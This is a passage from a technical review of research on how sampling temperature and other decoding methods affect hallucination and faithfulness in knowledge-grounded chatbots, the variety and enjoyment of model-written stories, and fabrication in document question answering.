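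Wizards also said things that no passage could support. In a conversation about Elvis Presley, one wizard said that their grandfather had heard Presley sing live in Memphis. This is normal for a person to say, but a chatbot has no grandfather, so the same sentence from a chatbot would be unsupported elaboration.

Dinan and colleagues then trained models to take the wizard's place. One kind picked its replies from those people had written in the training conversations, and the other wrote its own using beam search. The researchers tested each kind with and without access to Wikipedia. Workers chatted with a model for three to five turns and then rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured how many words the model's replies shared with the topic's Wikipedia article. They collected 546 conversations in all, including some between two people.

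| Conversation partner | Rating, familiar topics | Rating, new topics | Overlap with Wikipedia, familiar topics | Overlap, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.13 | 4.34 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Picks replies, no Wikipedia | 3.33 | 3.12 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Picks replies, with Wikipedia | 3.43 | 3.14 | 23.4 | 16.3 |
| Writes replies, no Wikipedia | 2.11 | 2.54 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| Writes replies, with Wikipedia | 2.92 | 2.93 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

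Access to Wikipedia clearly improved the ratings of the model that wrote its own replies. For the model that picked replies, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So a source can make a chatbot more engaging, but sticking close to the source's wording doesn't guarantee this. People got the highest ratings and shared the fewest words with Wikipedia on familiar topics. The model that shared the most words got lower ratings than both models that picked replies. For example, when someone wanted a showerhead with more water pressure, that model soon replied that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers.

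The models that picked replies benefited from human phrasing, which included invented experiences. One of them told a worker that it usually made its toga out of a bed sheet. The study didn't check replies for errors or vary the decoding method, so it can't show whether randomness made the conversations better or less accurate.

### Sampling moves replies away from the source

Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) did vary the decoding method in *Neural Path Hunter*. Their source was a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between two things, such as "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl". They trained GPT-2 further on conversations about films, books, music and sport, and gave it the relevant facts before each reply. Its replies didn't always stick to those facts. In the conversation about Dahl, it credited him with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible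 Man*, which H. G. Wells wrote.

The researchers collected 300 replies for each of five decoding settings, and three annotators judged each reply. A reply counted as hallucinated if the supplied facts didn't support it, so the test measured faithfulness. Replies such as "I don't know about that" counted as generic.

| Decoding | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
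| Greedy | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% | 81.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% | 83.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% | 83.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% | 87.7% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% | 80.3% |

Top-k sampling produced almost twice as many hallucinated replies as greedy decoding. Hallucination rates were still 24 percent for greedy decoding and 42 percent for top-k after excluding generic replies, which make no claims and could explain part of greedy decoding's advantage. With every method, most hallucinated replies added something from outside the supplied facts, as the claim about randomness predicts. The training data may have encouraged this, since about 55 percent of the human replies also named things that neither the conversation nor the nearby facts supported.

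Hallucination didn't always increase with randomness. Top-p sampling with p = 0.5 considers fewer tokens than with p = 0.9, yet it produced hallucinations slightly more often, although this difference could be due to chance. Dziri and colleagues concluded that more diverse replies are less faithful, citing top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which gave the fewest generic replies. This is weak evidence about diversity, because they counted generic replies instead of comparing several replies to the same message. The annotators also judged coherence and grammar, but not engagement.

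In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern with chatbots that searched Wikipedia for themselves. They trained BART, a model with 400 million parameters, on the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations. For each reply, they measured how many words it shared with the text that the human wizard had used at the same point. The score, called Knowledge F1, combines two shares:

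F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the source, and R is the share of the source's words that appear in the reply. If a 10-word reply shares 4 words with a 16-word source, P is 0.40, R is 0.25 and the score is about 31 percent. The table gives the scores for BART without passages and for two systems that combine passages in different ways.

| Decoding | No passages | Passages blended at each token | Passages read together |
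|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 26.5 | 27.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 14.4 | 19.0 | 19.9 |

Wider sampling lowered the overlap in all three systems. With p = 0.9, most of the benefit of having passages disappeared, although the two systems with passages still scored higher than BART did without them under beam search. Shuster and colleagues took the lower scores as a sign of more hallucination, but they didn't have people check the sampled replies. Word overlap is an imperfect substitute for such checks, because a reply that gives the wrong birth year can share nearly all its words with the source, and a faithful paraphrase may share few. In the researchers' other tests, systems with higher overlap did hallucinate less, but the correlation of −0.95 is based on only nine systems, one of which hallucinated far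 more than the rest.

In *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) later tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, the instruction-tuned model for which Li and colleagues had found mixed effects of sampling. They gave the model a relevant sentence before each reply, varied temperature and the top-p cut-off, and plotted faithfulness against diversity. As the replies became more varied and copied less from the source, fewer of them were faithful.

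They also compared decoding methods on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and on FaithDial, a version of it with replies edited to follow the source more closely. They used a trained classifier to label each reply as faithful or unfaithful, and GPT-4 to assess whether 200 of the replies were true. Diversity is a distinct-n score for two-word sequences, as a percentage.

| Decoding | Wizard: faithful | Wizard: true | Wizard: diversity | FaithDial: faithful | FaithDial: true | FaithDial: diversity |
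|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.5% | 87.0% | 40.3 | 36.5% | 89.0% | 39.0 |
| Beam search | 42.8% | 87.5% | 41.9 | 46.2% | 89.5% | 40.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 25.3% | 81.5% | 44.6 | 29.2% | 79.5% | 43.5 |
| Factual-nucleus | 26.4% | 84.0% | 43.1 | 31.3% | 83.0% | 42.3 |

Compared with greedy decoding, top-p sampling raised diversity by about four points and lowered faithfulness by six or seven. It also lowered the share of true replies by 5.5 points on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and 9.5 on FaithDial. The first drop could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. Factual-nucleus sampling, which reduces randomness toward the end of each sentence, scored between the other two methods on every measure. The *Wizard of Wikipedia* figures are for familiar topics.

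With greedy decoding, more than half of the *Wizard of Wikipedia* replies were apparently true but not supported by the passage, so a drop in faithfulness overstates how much false information a user would receive. The trade-off between diversity and faithfulness appeared when the researchers added randomness. The two didn't always move in opposite directions, though, since beam search was both more faithful and more diverse than greedy decoding, and neither method is random.

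Sampling does more harm here than when Li and colleagues asked Llama 2-Chat questions without a source. The source probably explains part of the difference. Dziri and colleagues suggest that a model given the relevant facts usually assigns the highest probability to the correct reply. Without a source, the most probable answer is wrong more often, so greedy decoding has less of an advantage.

### Less hallucination with little loss of engagement

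Shuster and colleagues also had researchers from their own lab judge the same replies for both engagement and hallucination. These annotators read 100 replies from each system to messages on topics that weren't in the training data. They also saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the source sentence. They answered whether each reply engaged them and made them want to continue the conversation, and whether any of it was factually incorrect, which was the measure of hallucination.

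Without passages, BART said that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With passages, it gave his birth year correctly as 1977. The table compares BART without passages to several ways of using them:

| System | Passages | Engaging | Contains correct information | Contains false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
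| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 77.4% | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 81.9% | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| RAG-Turn | 5 | 85.0% | 94.0% | 21.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

RAG-Sequence bases a whole reply on one passage at a time, while RAG-Token combines the predictions from all the passages at each token. RAG-Turn searches separately for each turn of the conversation, and FiD-RAG uses all the passages together.

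Every system given passages hallucinated much less than BART alone. RAG-Turn cut the rate from 68.2 to 21.0 percent and lost only half a point of engagement. With about 100 replies per system, differences in engagement of less than roughly 11 points could be due to chance, so most of the drops, including RAG-Turn's, are inconclusive. Shuster and colleagues concluded that factuality doesn't seem to reduce conversational ability. That's fair for the best systems, but RAG-Sequence lost 14 points of engagement, and the researchers attributed such drops to replies that relied too heavily on the source.

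A smaller trade-off appears among the systems that used passages. The two with the lowest hallucination rates, FiD-RAG with five passages and RAG-Sequence, were less engaging than RAG-Turn. Giving RAG-Token or FiD-RAG 25 passages instead of five raised engagement by three to five points but also raised hallucination, from 7.9 to 19.8 percent for FiD-RAG. The researchers suspected that models confuse facts when they combine many documents. Across all nine systems, the correlation between engagement and word overlap with the source was −0.66, so people seem to enjoy replies less when a chatbot mostly recites the source.

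The researchers tuned these systems for beam search, and the systems differed in how they found and combined passages, so none of this trade-off came from changing how randomly the models chose words. The ratings also don't show how much of the appeal came from invented details and how much from a casual tone, since BART without passages differed in both. Annotators had the correct facts in front of them and marked 68.2 percent of its replies as partly false, yet they found 85.5 percent engaging.

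### Randomness where the source has little effect

If the problem is that sampling replaces facts the source has made clear, then a decoding method could reduce randomness only at those points. Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023), in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, proposed a temperature that changes with the source's effect on each token. According to *kl guided sampling*, the notes that accompany their code, the model runs twice in parallel, once with the source and once without it. The method then compares the two sets of probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

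D = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i with the source, and qᵢ is its probability without the source. The divergence is zero when the source doesn't change the token probabilities.

Suppose a passage says that Elvis Presley released "Heartbreak Hotel" in 1956, and the chatbot is about to write the year. Without the passage, it gives 1956 a probability of 0.40 and two neighboring years 0.30 each. With the passage, 1956 rises to 0.96 and the others fall to 0.02 each. The divergence between the two distributions is about 1.06, so the source clearly matters and the temperature should be low. At the start of the reply, the words "like", "love" and "enjoy" might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 with the passage and 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 without it. This divergence is less than 0.02, so the chatbot can choose more freely.

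*Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) expresses the method as raising the model's probabilities to the power 1 + λ, where λ depends on the input with and without the source. Ordinary temperature uses the power 1/T, so the effective temperature is:

T = 1 / (1 + λ)

When λ is 0, the temperature is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. If λ is 1 when the model reaches the year, the temperature is 0.5 and the chance of a wrong year falls from 4 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The model can still produce either "like" or "love".

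Chang and colleagues found a trade-off in their experiments between how diverse the output was and how well the source supported it. Their method did better than ordinary top-k and top-p sampling on summarization and on answering questions in conversation. It protects details that the source contains, but it may do little to stop the chatbot from adding others. If the passage doesn't name the songwriter, for example, it may hardly change the probabilities of the candidate names. The temperature then stays high, and the chatbot can invent a name.

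DoGe, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, also compares the model's predictions with and without the source, but it switches between two decoding methods instead of adjusting the temperature. It first calculates a confidence score for each set of predictions:

F = √(p_max / (1 + H)) − γ

In this formula, p_max is the probability of the most likely token, H is the entropy of the distribution, and γ is a threshold that developers set. The score is high when one token has most of the probability and the rest isn't spread across many tokens.

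The rule then works as follows:

1. If the model's score is above zero without the source, DoGe hides the source and uses top-p sampling with p = 0.9.
2. If seeing the source lowers the score, DoGe also hides it and samples, on the assumption that the source is irrelevant at that point.
3. Otherwise, DoGe shows the source and picks a token that fits it well.

Here are three invented examples with a threshold of 0.5. The scores are shown before subtracting the threshold.

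| Next token | Score without source | Score with source | What DoGe does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous date the model knows | 0.85 | 0.90 | Samples without the source |
| A detail the model hasn't learned | 0.29 | 0.75 | Uses the source |
| The first word of a friendly remark | 0.20 | 0.17 | Samples without the source |

REAL sampling uses models of different sizes to tell whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because it could reasonably say many things. DoGe uses the source text to make the same distinction. Without the source, the model is unsure of both a factual detail it hasn't learned and the wording of a friendly remark. Adding the source makes it more certain only of the detail.

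When DoGe uses the source, it scores the four most probable tokens and picks the highest-scoring one, with no random sampling. The score is the model's probability for the token, weighted 0.25, plus how closely the token relates to the source, weighted 0.35, minus a penalty for similarity to earlier text, weighted 0.40.

A method can beat ordinary sampling on both diversity and accuracy. On the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations, 43.9 percent of replies from one such method, DoGe, were faithful and 87.5 percent were true, with a diversity score of 49.6. The replies were more diverse than those from top-p sampling and at least as accurate as those from greedy decoding. On FaithDial, the figures were 48.0 percent, 91.0 percent and 47.5.

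Yang and colleagues also tested DoGe with parts of the method removed. Without the switching, DoGe always used the source, and diversity on *Wizard of Wikipedia* fell from 49.6 to 45.4, but faithfulness and factuality barely changed. When they kept the switching but removed the extra scores for choosing tokens, faithfulness fell from 43.9 to 31.0 percent. So the switching mainly added variety, while the scoring kept replies close to the source. Removing only the penalty for similarity to earlier text reduced diversity about as much as removing the switching did, which means that much of DoGe's variety comes from a rule that isn't random.

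DoGe's weak point is its first step, because a model can be confident and wrong. If Llama 2-Chat is confident in a false date, DoGe hides the passage that would correct it. Yang and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't check the source, so a false passage can produce a false reply. Entropy may not be the best signal for switching either. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses a trained classifier to switch between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling. This method did better than two entropy-based rules, although the reported comparison measured the quality and diversity of answers, not engagement in conversation.

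Yang and colleagues asked five annotators to compare replies to 100 messages from *Wizard of Wikipedia* and choose which was more interesting, which fitted the conversation better and which had fewer factual errors. The researchers report that DoGe outperformed the other decoding methods, with moderate agreement between annotators. In one example, beam search mostly copied the source sentence about Michael Jordan, while top-p sampling made two mistakes about the teams he had played for. DoGe's reply added information from outside the source without these errors.

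This test comes closer to testing the full claim than Shuster and colleagues' test does, because people judged the same replies for engagement and accuracy, and the decoding method was what differed. But DoGe combines sampling with a bias toward the source and a penalty for repetition, so a preference for its replies doesn't show that people liked the randomness.

A separate test by Yang and colleagues offers some evidence against that explanation. They asked GPT-4 to rate replies from 1 to 3 on three qualities, including "informativeness", which covered how much intriguing knowledge a reply contained. On new *Wizard of Wikipedia* topics, top-p sampling scored 1.91 for informativeness and greedy decoding 2.26. Top-p sampling also scored lower for naturalness and coherence, and the order was the same on FaithDial. DoGe scored highest on all three qualities in both datasets. GPT-4's ratings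 can't replace people's, but they suggest that the variety added by sampling alone didn't make Llama 2-Chat's replies more interesting.

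## Short stories written at different temperatures

Randomness should be easiest to justify in fiction, where invented details don't count as hallucinations. The remaining questions are whether it produces variety and whether people enjoy the result. Experiments have mostly found that a higher temperature adds some variety but little creativity. Recent studies of readers also suggest that novelty isn't what they enjoy most in a story.

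### One prompt at seven temperatures

People often call temperature the "creativity parameter". Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this description in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat a single instruction, "Write a story," and varied only the temperature, from 0.001 to 2. At every setting, they limited sampling to the 50 most probable tokens (top-k sampling with k = 50), because text quality deteriorates quickly at high temperatures without a cut-off.

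The researchers treated the story from greedy decoding (the "greedy story") as the model's most typical response to the prompt and measured how much the other stories differed from it.

The researchers first compared 100 stories per temperature by computer. Even at temperatures below 1, the wording differed from that of the story produced by greedy decoding, and temperatures above 1 didn't necessarily make it differ much more. Similarity in meaning fell slightly as the temperature rose, but the ranges for different temperatures overlapped heavily. They concluded that a higher temperature makes an unusual story more likely to appear in a small batch, but doesn't widen the range of stories the model can produce.

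Thirty-six people, most with little experience of writing or reviewing stories, then rated five stories each from a set of 31. They knew that a language model had written the stories, but not that the temperature varied. They compared each story with the greedy one for novelty (how different it was) and typicality (how similar its form was). They also rated its cohesion (how well its sentences, characters and events fitted together) and its coherence (how easy it was to understand). All the scales ran from 1 to 5, but higher coherence scores meant that a story was harder to understand, so the table calls this measure difficulty.

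| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.308 | 0.138 | 0.547 |
| Typicality | −0.095 | 0.118 | 0.664 |
| Cohesion | −0.181 | 0.112 | 0.596 |
| Difficulty | +0.240 | 0.122 | 0.749 |

Only the changes in novelty and difficulty were statistically significant, and both were small. Going from temperature 0 to 2 would raise novelty by about 0.6 points and difficulty by about 0.5. The stories were still fairly easy to follow, with an average difficulty of 2.13.

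Agreement between raters, measured by Cronbach's alpha, averaged 0.639, slightly below the usual standard of 0.7. Raters agreed least about novelty, the quality that provides the study's main evidence in favor of raising the temperature. Some counted a switch to another genre, such as fantasy, as novel, while others looked at structure or compared the endings. Because the study used one prompt and about five stories per temperature, the effect on novelty could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

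Peeperkorn and colleagues describe the link between temperature and novelty as weak and the link between temperature and incoherence as moderate. These labels describe how much of the variation in ratings their statistical models explained, including variation due to differences between participants. Temperature itself had a slightly larger effect on novelty than on incoherence. The results therefore suggest a trade-off between novelty and coherence, but they don't show that raising the temperature reduces coherence more than it increases novelty.

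The researchers rated the stories on qualities they considered necessary for creativity, but deliberately didn't ask whether the stories were creative. A story that is slightly more novel but slightly harder to follow isn't clearly more creative. They also didn't ask whether anyone enjoyed the stories.

### More variety without more creativity

*LLM Discussion* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored the creativity of ideas rather than stories. GPT-3.5 took the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork, at temperatures from 0 to 2. ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 for originality and for elaboration (how much detail they contained).

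As the temperature rose, the answers overlapped less with each other, but their creativity scores barely changed and sometimes fell. At temperatures of 1.6 and above, the model produced nonsense such as unrecognizable symbols. A language model assigned the scores. Its originality scores agreed with the average human rating about as well as one person's ratings agreed with other people's, but its elaboration scores were less reliable.

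Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues gave four copies of the model different roles, such as futurist or environmentalist, and had them discuss ideas for five rounds. Human ratings of originality rose from 2.50 for a single model to 3.84 for the group.

Later studies mostly agree that temperature isn't a dependable way to increase creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) used a word-association test and found that higher temperatures made answers more novel in some model families and less novel in others. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and its measure of "convergent" creativity, which it distinguishes from the ability to produce many different ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) set GPT-4 Turbo's temperature to 0.5 for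 stories that people and AI wrote together, because earlier work had found that moderately low temperatures can maximize creativity with little loss of diversity.

Temperature also appears to affect creativity predictably. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and Kaushal (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. A measure of how temperature had reshaped the token probabilities predicted how judges ranked the responses to each prompt. The correlation was 0.918 with the average ranking by two language models, and 0.870 with the majority ranking by three people on 150 prompts. The correlation would be just as strong if judges reliably ranked the most random response last, so it doesn't show that a higher temperature is better.

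Raising the temperature doesn't add much variety on some newer models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and top-p cut-offs from 0.85 to 1.0. Only the version from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, became noticeably more varied. Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose, but its stories were still rarely judged closer to a human story. The top-p cut-off had no consistent effect.

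The researchers attribute this to post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which can leave a model's probabilities largely unaffected by temperature. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative 0.001. At a temperature of 1.5, the first word still has a probability of 0.99. If most of the model's word choices are this lopsided, it will keep producing nearly the same story.

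### Why a higher temperature can lose good stories

A higher temperature may reduce the range of good stories a model produces, even when it makes the text more random. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain this using precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible as human writing, and recall, the share of human writing that the outputs cover. A model that writes only competent stories about dragons has high precision and low recall. Unlike distinct-n, recall doesn't rise when a model adds gibberish, because gibberish doesn't resemble human writing.

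In their simplest form, the two measures only consider which texts are possible. Temperature can't change that, because the softmax formula gives every token at least a tiny probability. The researchers therefore also use a version that compares probabilities:

recall = Σₓ min(P(x), Q(x) / λ)

P(x) is the probability of text x in human writing, Q(x) is its probability under the model, and λ sets how strict the comparison is. If λ is 0.5, a text counts in full when Q(x) is at least half of P(x), and only in part when Q(x) is less than half.

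The same calculation works for a single word. In an invented example, ten words would be good choices at some point in a story, and human writers use each of them 10 percent of the time. The model gives five of them a probability of 15 percent each and the other five 4 percent each. It spreads the remaining 5 percent evenly over 9,990 words that would make no sense there. The table shows how temperature changes these probabilities.

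| Temperature | Each favored word | Each neglected word | All bad words together | Recall (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 15.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 13.6% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 11.7% | 3.9% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 88.4% | 0.23 |

A slightly higher temperature makes the model's choices more varied by shifting some probability from the favored words to the neglected ones. But it also makes the bad words more likely, and there are so many of them that a further increase soon lowers the probability of all the good words. At a temperature of 2, the model picks each neglected word only a fifth as often as at 1.

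Verine and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model. Precision falls as the temperature rises. Recall may rise at first, but under mild conditions, such as a vocabulary much larger than the set of acceptable words, it falls beyond a certain temperature. Real stories allow more word choices than code does, but most words still don't fit. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the next-token probability falls on less than 4 percent of the vocabulary in stories, and on 0.03 percent in code.

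Models were also tested on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts and human-written stories from Reddit. Lowering the temperature increased precision but reduced recall. Raising it improved recall little or not at all before recall fell, as the theory predicts.

Training might recover the stories a model leaves out, even if changing the temperature can't. The researchers changed the training objective to reward coverage of human writing. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, recall rose from 8.9 to 12.6 percent, while precision stayed at about 81 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0 percent, but precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9 percent, so training for recall can also reduce quality. The researchers describe high recall as key to engaging content in creative tasks, but they didn't test this with readers.

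### Other ways to vary a story

Another option is to raise the temperature but exclude the bad words. The min-p method keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of one tenth, it would keep all ten good words in the example above and remove every bad one, even at a temperature of 2. Each neglected word would then have a probability of 6.8 percent, more than at any temperature in the table. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would fail here if applied after the temperature, because the good words would hold less than 12 percent of the probability and it would have to keep thousands of bad ones to reach 90 percent.

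*p-less Sampling* (2025) compared these methods on 100 prompts from WritingPrompts. An automatic evaluation compared each story with one the same model wrote at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won with Llama 2 7B, adjusted for story length. P-less, the paper's own method, has no cut-off setting for users to adjust.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | P-less |
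|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 55.1 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 65.6 |

At a temperature of 1.5, top-p stories were almost always worse than the comparison story, while min-p stories were about as good as at 1. Min-p therefore kept the higher temperature from making the stories worse, but the higher temperature didn't improve them. P-less stories scored higher at 2 than at 1, although with 100 prompts the difference could be due to chance. The test included only one story per prompt from each method, so it doesn't show whether higher temperatures made the stories more varied.

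In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) instead trained a model to write varied stories. Their method, DivLM, first trains the base version of Llama 3.1 8B further on novels and stories, which makes its output more varied but makes it worse at following instructions and finishing stories. It then restores some of the model's ability to follow instructions by adding back 60 percent of the difference between the original instruction-tuned model and its base model. Higher percentages improved quality but reduced diversity.

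The model then writes ten stories for each prompt, and training rewards it when the stories differ in genre, tone, style and names. A story earns this reward only if it passes a quality check, so the model can't succeed by writing varied nonsense.

The table shows how much ten stories for the same prompt differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Human-written stories for the same prompts scored 0.297.

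| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| DivLM | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.236 |

DivLM's stories were much more varied at a temperature of 0.8 than the original model's were at 1.2. Training increased the variety score by about 0.1 at every temperature, while raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 increased it by only about 0.02. According to the automatic quality checks, training didn't make the stories less coherent. DivLM finished 98.5 percent of its stories, compared with 72.6 percent for the original model.

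Three people also rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. A competing training method, DDPO, scored 1.79 and 2.95, although its stories were slightly more varied than DivLM's by the automatic measure. Almost none of DDPO's stories were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may not give much credit for variety when the stories are bad. The raters didn't score the original model's stories, so the human scores don't show how much DivLM improved on it.

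The researchers designed the reward for different names so that the model wouldn't simply add more characters to its stories. In their tests, ten stories from the trained model contained about as many different names as ten from the original model, but fewer of those names appeared in more than one story. This is an improvement, but the study didn't test whether the training also changed the model's answers to factual questions.

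Changing the prompt is simpler because it needs no training. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos mention several such methods, including Verbalized Sampling, in which the model writes several responses and gives a probability for each. But simply asking for something different may not be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, models kept writing similar stories even when told to avoid the ones they had already written.

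### What readers enjoy

Even if a method makes stories more novel, readers may not enjoy them more. In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment* (2026), Sathya, Huang and Cheng asked 115 people to each read one of 12 stories by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The stories had surreal, melancholic, witty or clinical tones. Readers rated creativity and enjoyment straight away, then 11 features of the story, then creativity again.

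Readers who found a story creative usually enjoyed it too, with a correlation of 0.757 between the two ratings. Sixteen readers gave a story a high final rating for creativity but a low one for enjoyment, and only four did the opposite.

The researchers grouped the features into four qualities and estimated how much each contributed to the initial ratings:

| Quality | Weight for creativity | Weight for enjoyment |
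|---|---|---|
| Novelty (fresh vocabulary, unusual plot, surprise) | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Resonance (emotional impact, empathy, thought) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Value (engagement, style, logical coherence) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Adherence (keeping to the topic and tone) | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Novelty contributed to judgments of creativity but added essentially nothing to enjoyment once the other qualities were taken into account. Sathya and colleagues conclude that creativity judgments rely mainly on novelty and enjoyment on emotional resonance. But in these estimates, resonance mattered more than novelty even for creativity. In the paper's separate estimates for individual features, emotional impact plays only a small role in enjoyment. Novelty matters less for enjoyment than for creativity in both sets of estimates, but the importance of emotion remains uncertain. It is unsurprising that "value" predicts enjoyment,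 because it includes a rating of how engaging the story was.

In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), the same team reports that empathy contributed most to enjoyment, at 20.8 percent, but accounted for less than 1 percent of judged creativity. Fresh vocabulary accounted for 17.6 percent of creativity ratings after reflection and only 4.5 percent of enjoyment. These results bear on the claim about randomness because temperature directly affects word choice but has no comparably direct effect on whether readers care about a character.

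Sathya and colleagues also state that higher temperature increased creativity and reduced enjoyment in their experiments. But Gemini wrote all 12 stories at its default settings, and the paper reports no comparison of temperatures, so the statement is consistent with their theory but isn't evidence for it.

Readers may care more about variation within a story than about unusual words. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) studied how suspense and humor rise and fall over a text. In their stand-up example, a human comedian spends time on the setup before the punchline, while an ordinary language model puts a punchline in nearly every passage. The researchers trained a small model to predict how readers would respond to the next passage of a human story, then used its predictions to guide a larger model. The resulting patterns of suspense and humor were 12 to 35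 percent closer to those in human stories. They didn't measure whether people enjoyed these stories more, because readers disagreed so much that a direct comparison would have needed too many ratings.

People can also enjoy a model's stories even when they lack variety. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared stories by language models with human ones, and 67 percent of their preference ratings favored the model's story as more enjoyable. Someone who reads only one story can't tell that the model would have written nearly the same one for the next person. The repetition matters more to a writer who asks for ten ideas and keeps getting the same one.

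## Factual questions put to instruction-tuned models

Sampling made base models invent many more names and dates than greedy decoding did, but most people now ask instruction-tuned models their questions. Researchers have recently compared how often these models hallucinate at temperatures between 0 and 1. The rates mostly differed by a few percentage points or less, sometimes rising with temperature and sometimes falling, and they depend far more on which model is used.

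### Questions the documents can't answer

Roig (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, giving documents to 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters and asking questions about them. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. The documents filled about 32,000 tokens in the easiest version and 200,000 in the hardest, which only 11 models could handle.

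Roig used templates to generate the documents from a database of invented facts, so software could check every answer against the database. Some questions deliberately asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The correct response to these questions is that the documents don't contain the answer. Any specific answer is therefore invented, and Roig calls the error rate on these questions the fabrication rate.

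For each combination of model, document length and hardware, Roig recorded which temperature gave the best result. There were 90 combinations.

| Measure | T = 0 was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

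Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination "for the majority of models", but the 53 percent is a share of combinations, and many models appear in several of them. The comparison also favors the higher temperatures, because it sets T = 0 against the best of three other settings. If temperature made no difference, each setting would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the combinations, so one of the higher temperatures would have it in about 75 percent. The actual figure was only 53 percent, so T = 0 had the lowest rate more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence for the usual advice to turn the temperature down.

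With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had a gap of 7.9 points. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated slightly more as the temperature rose. With 128,000 tokens of documents, its fabrication rate went from 7.7 percent at T = 0 to 9.8 percent at T = 1.

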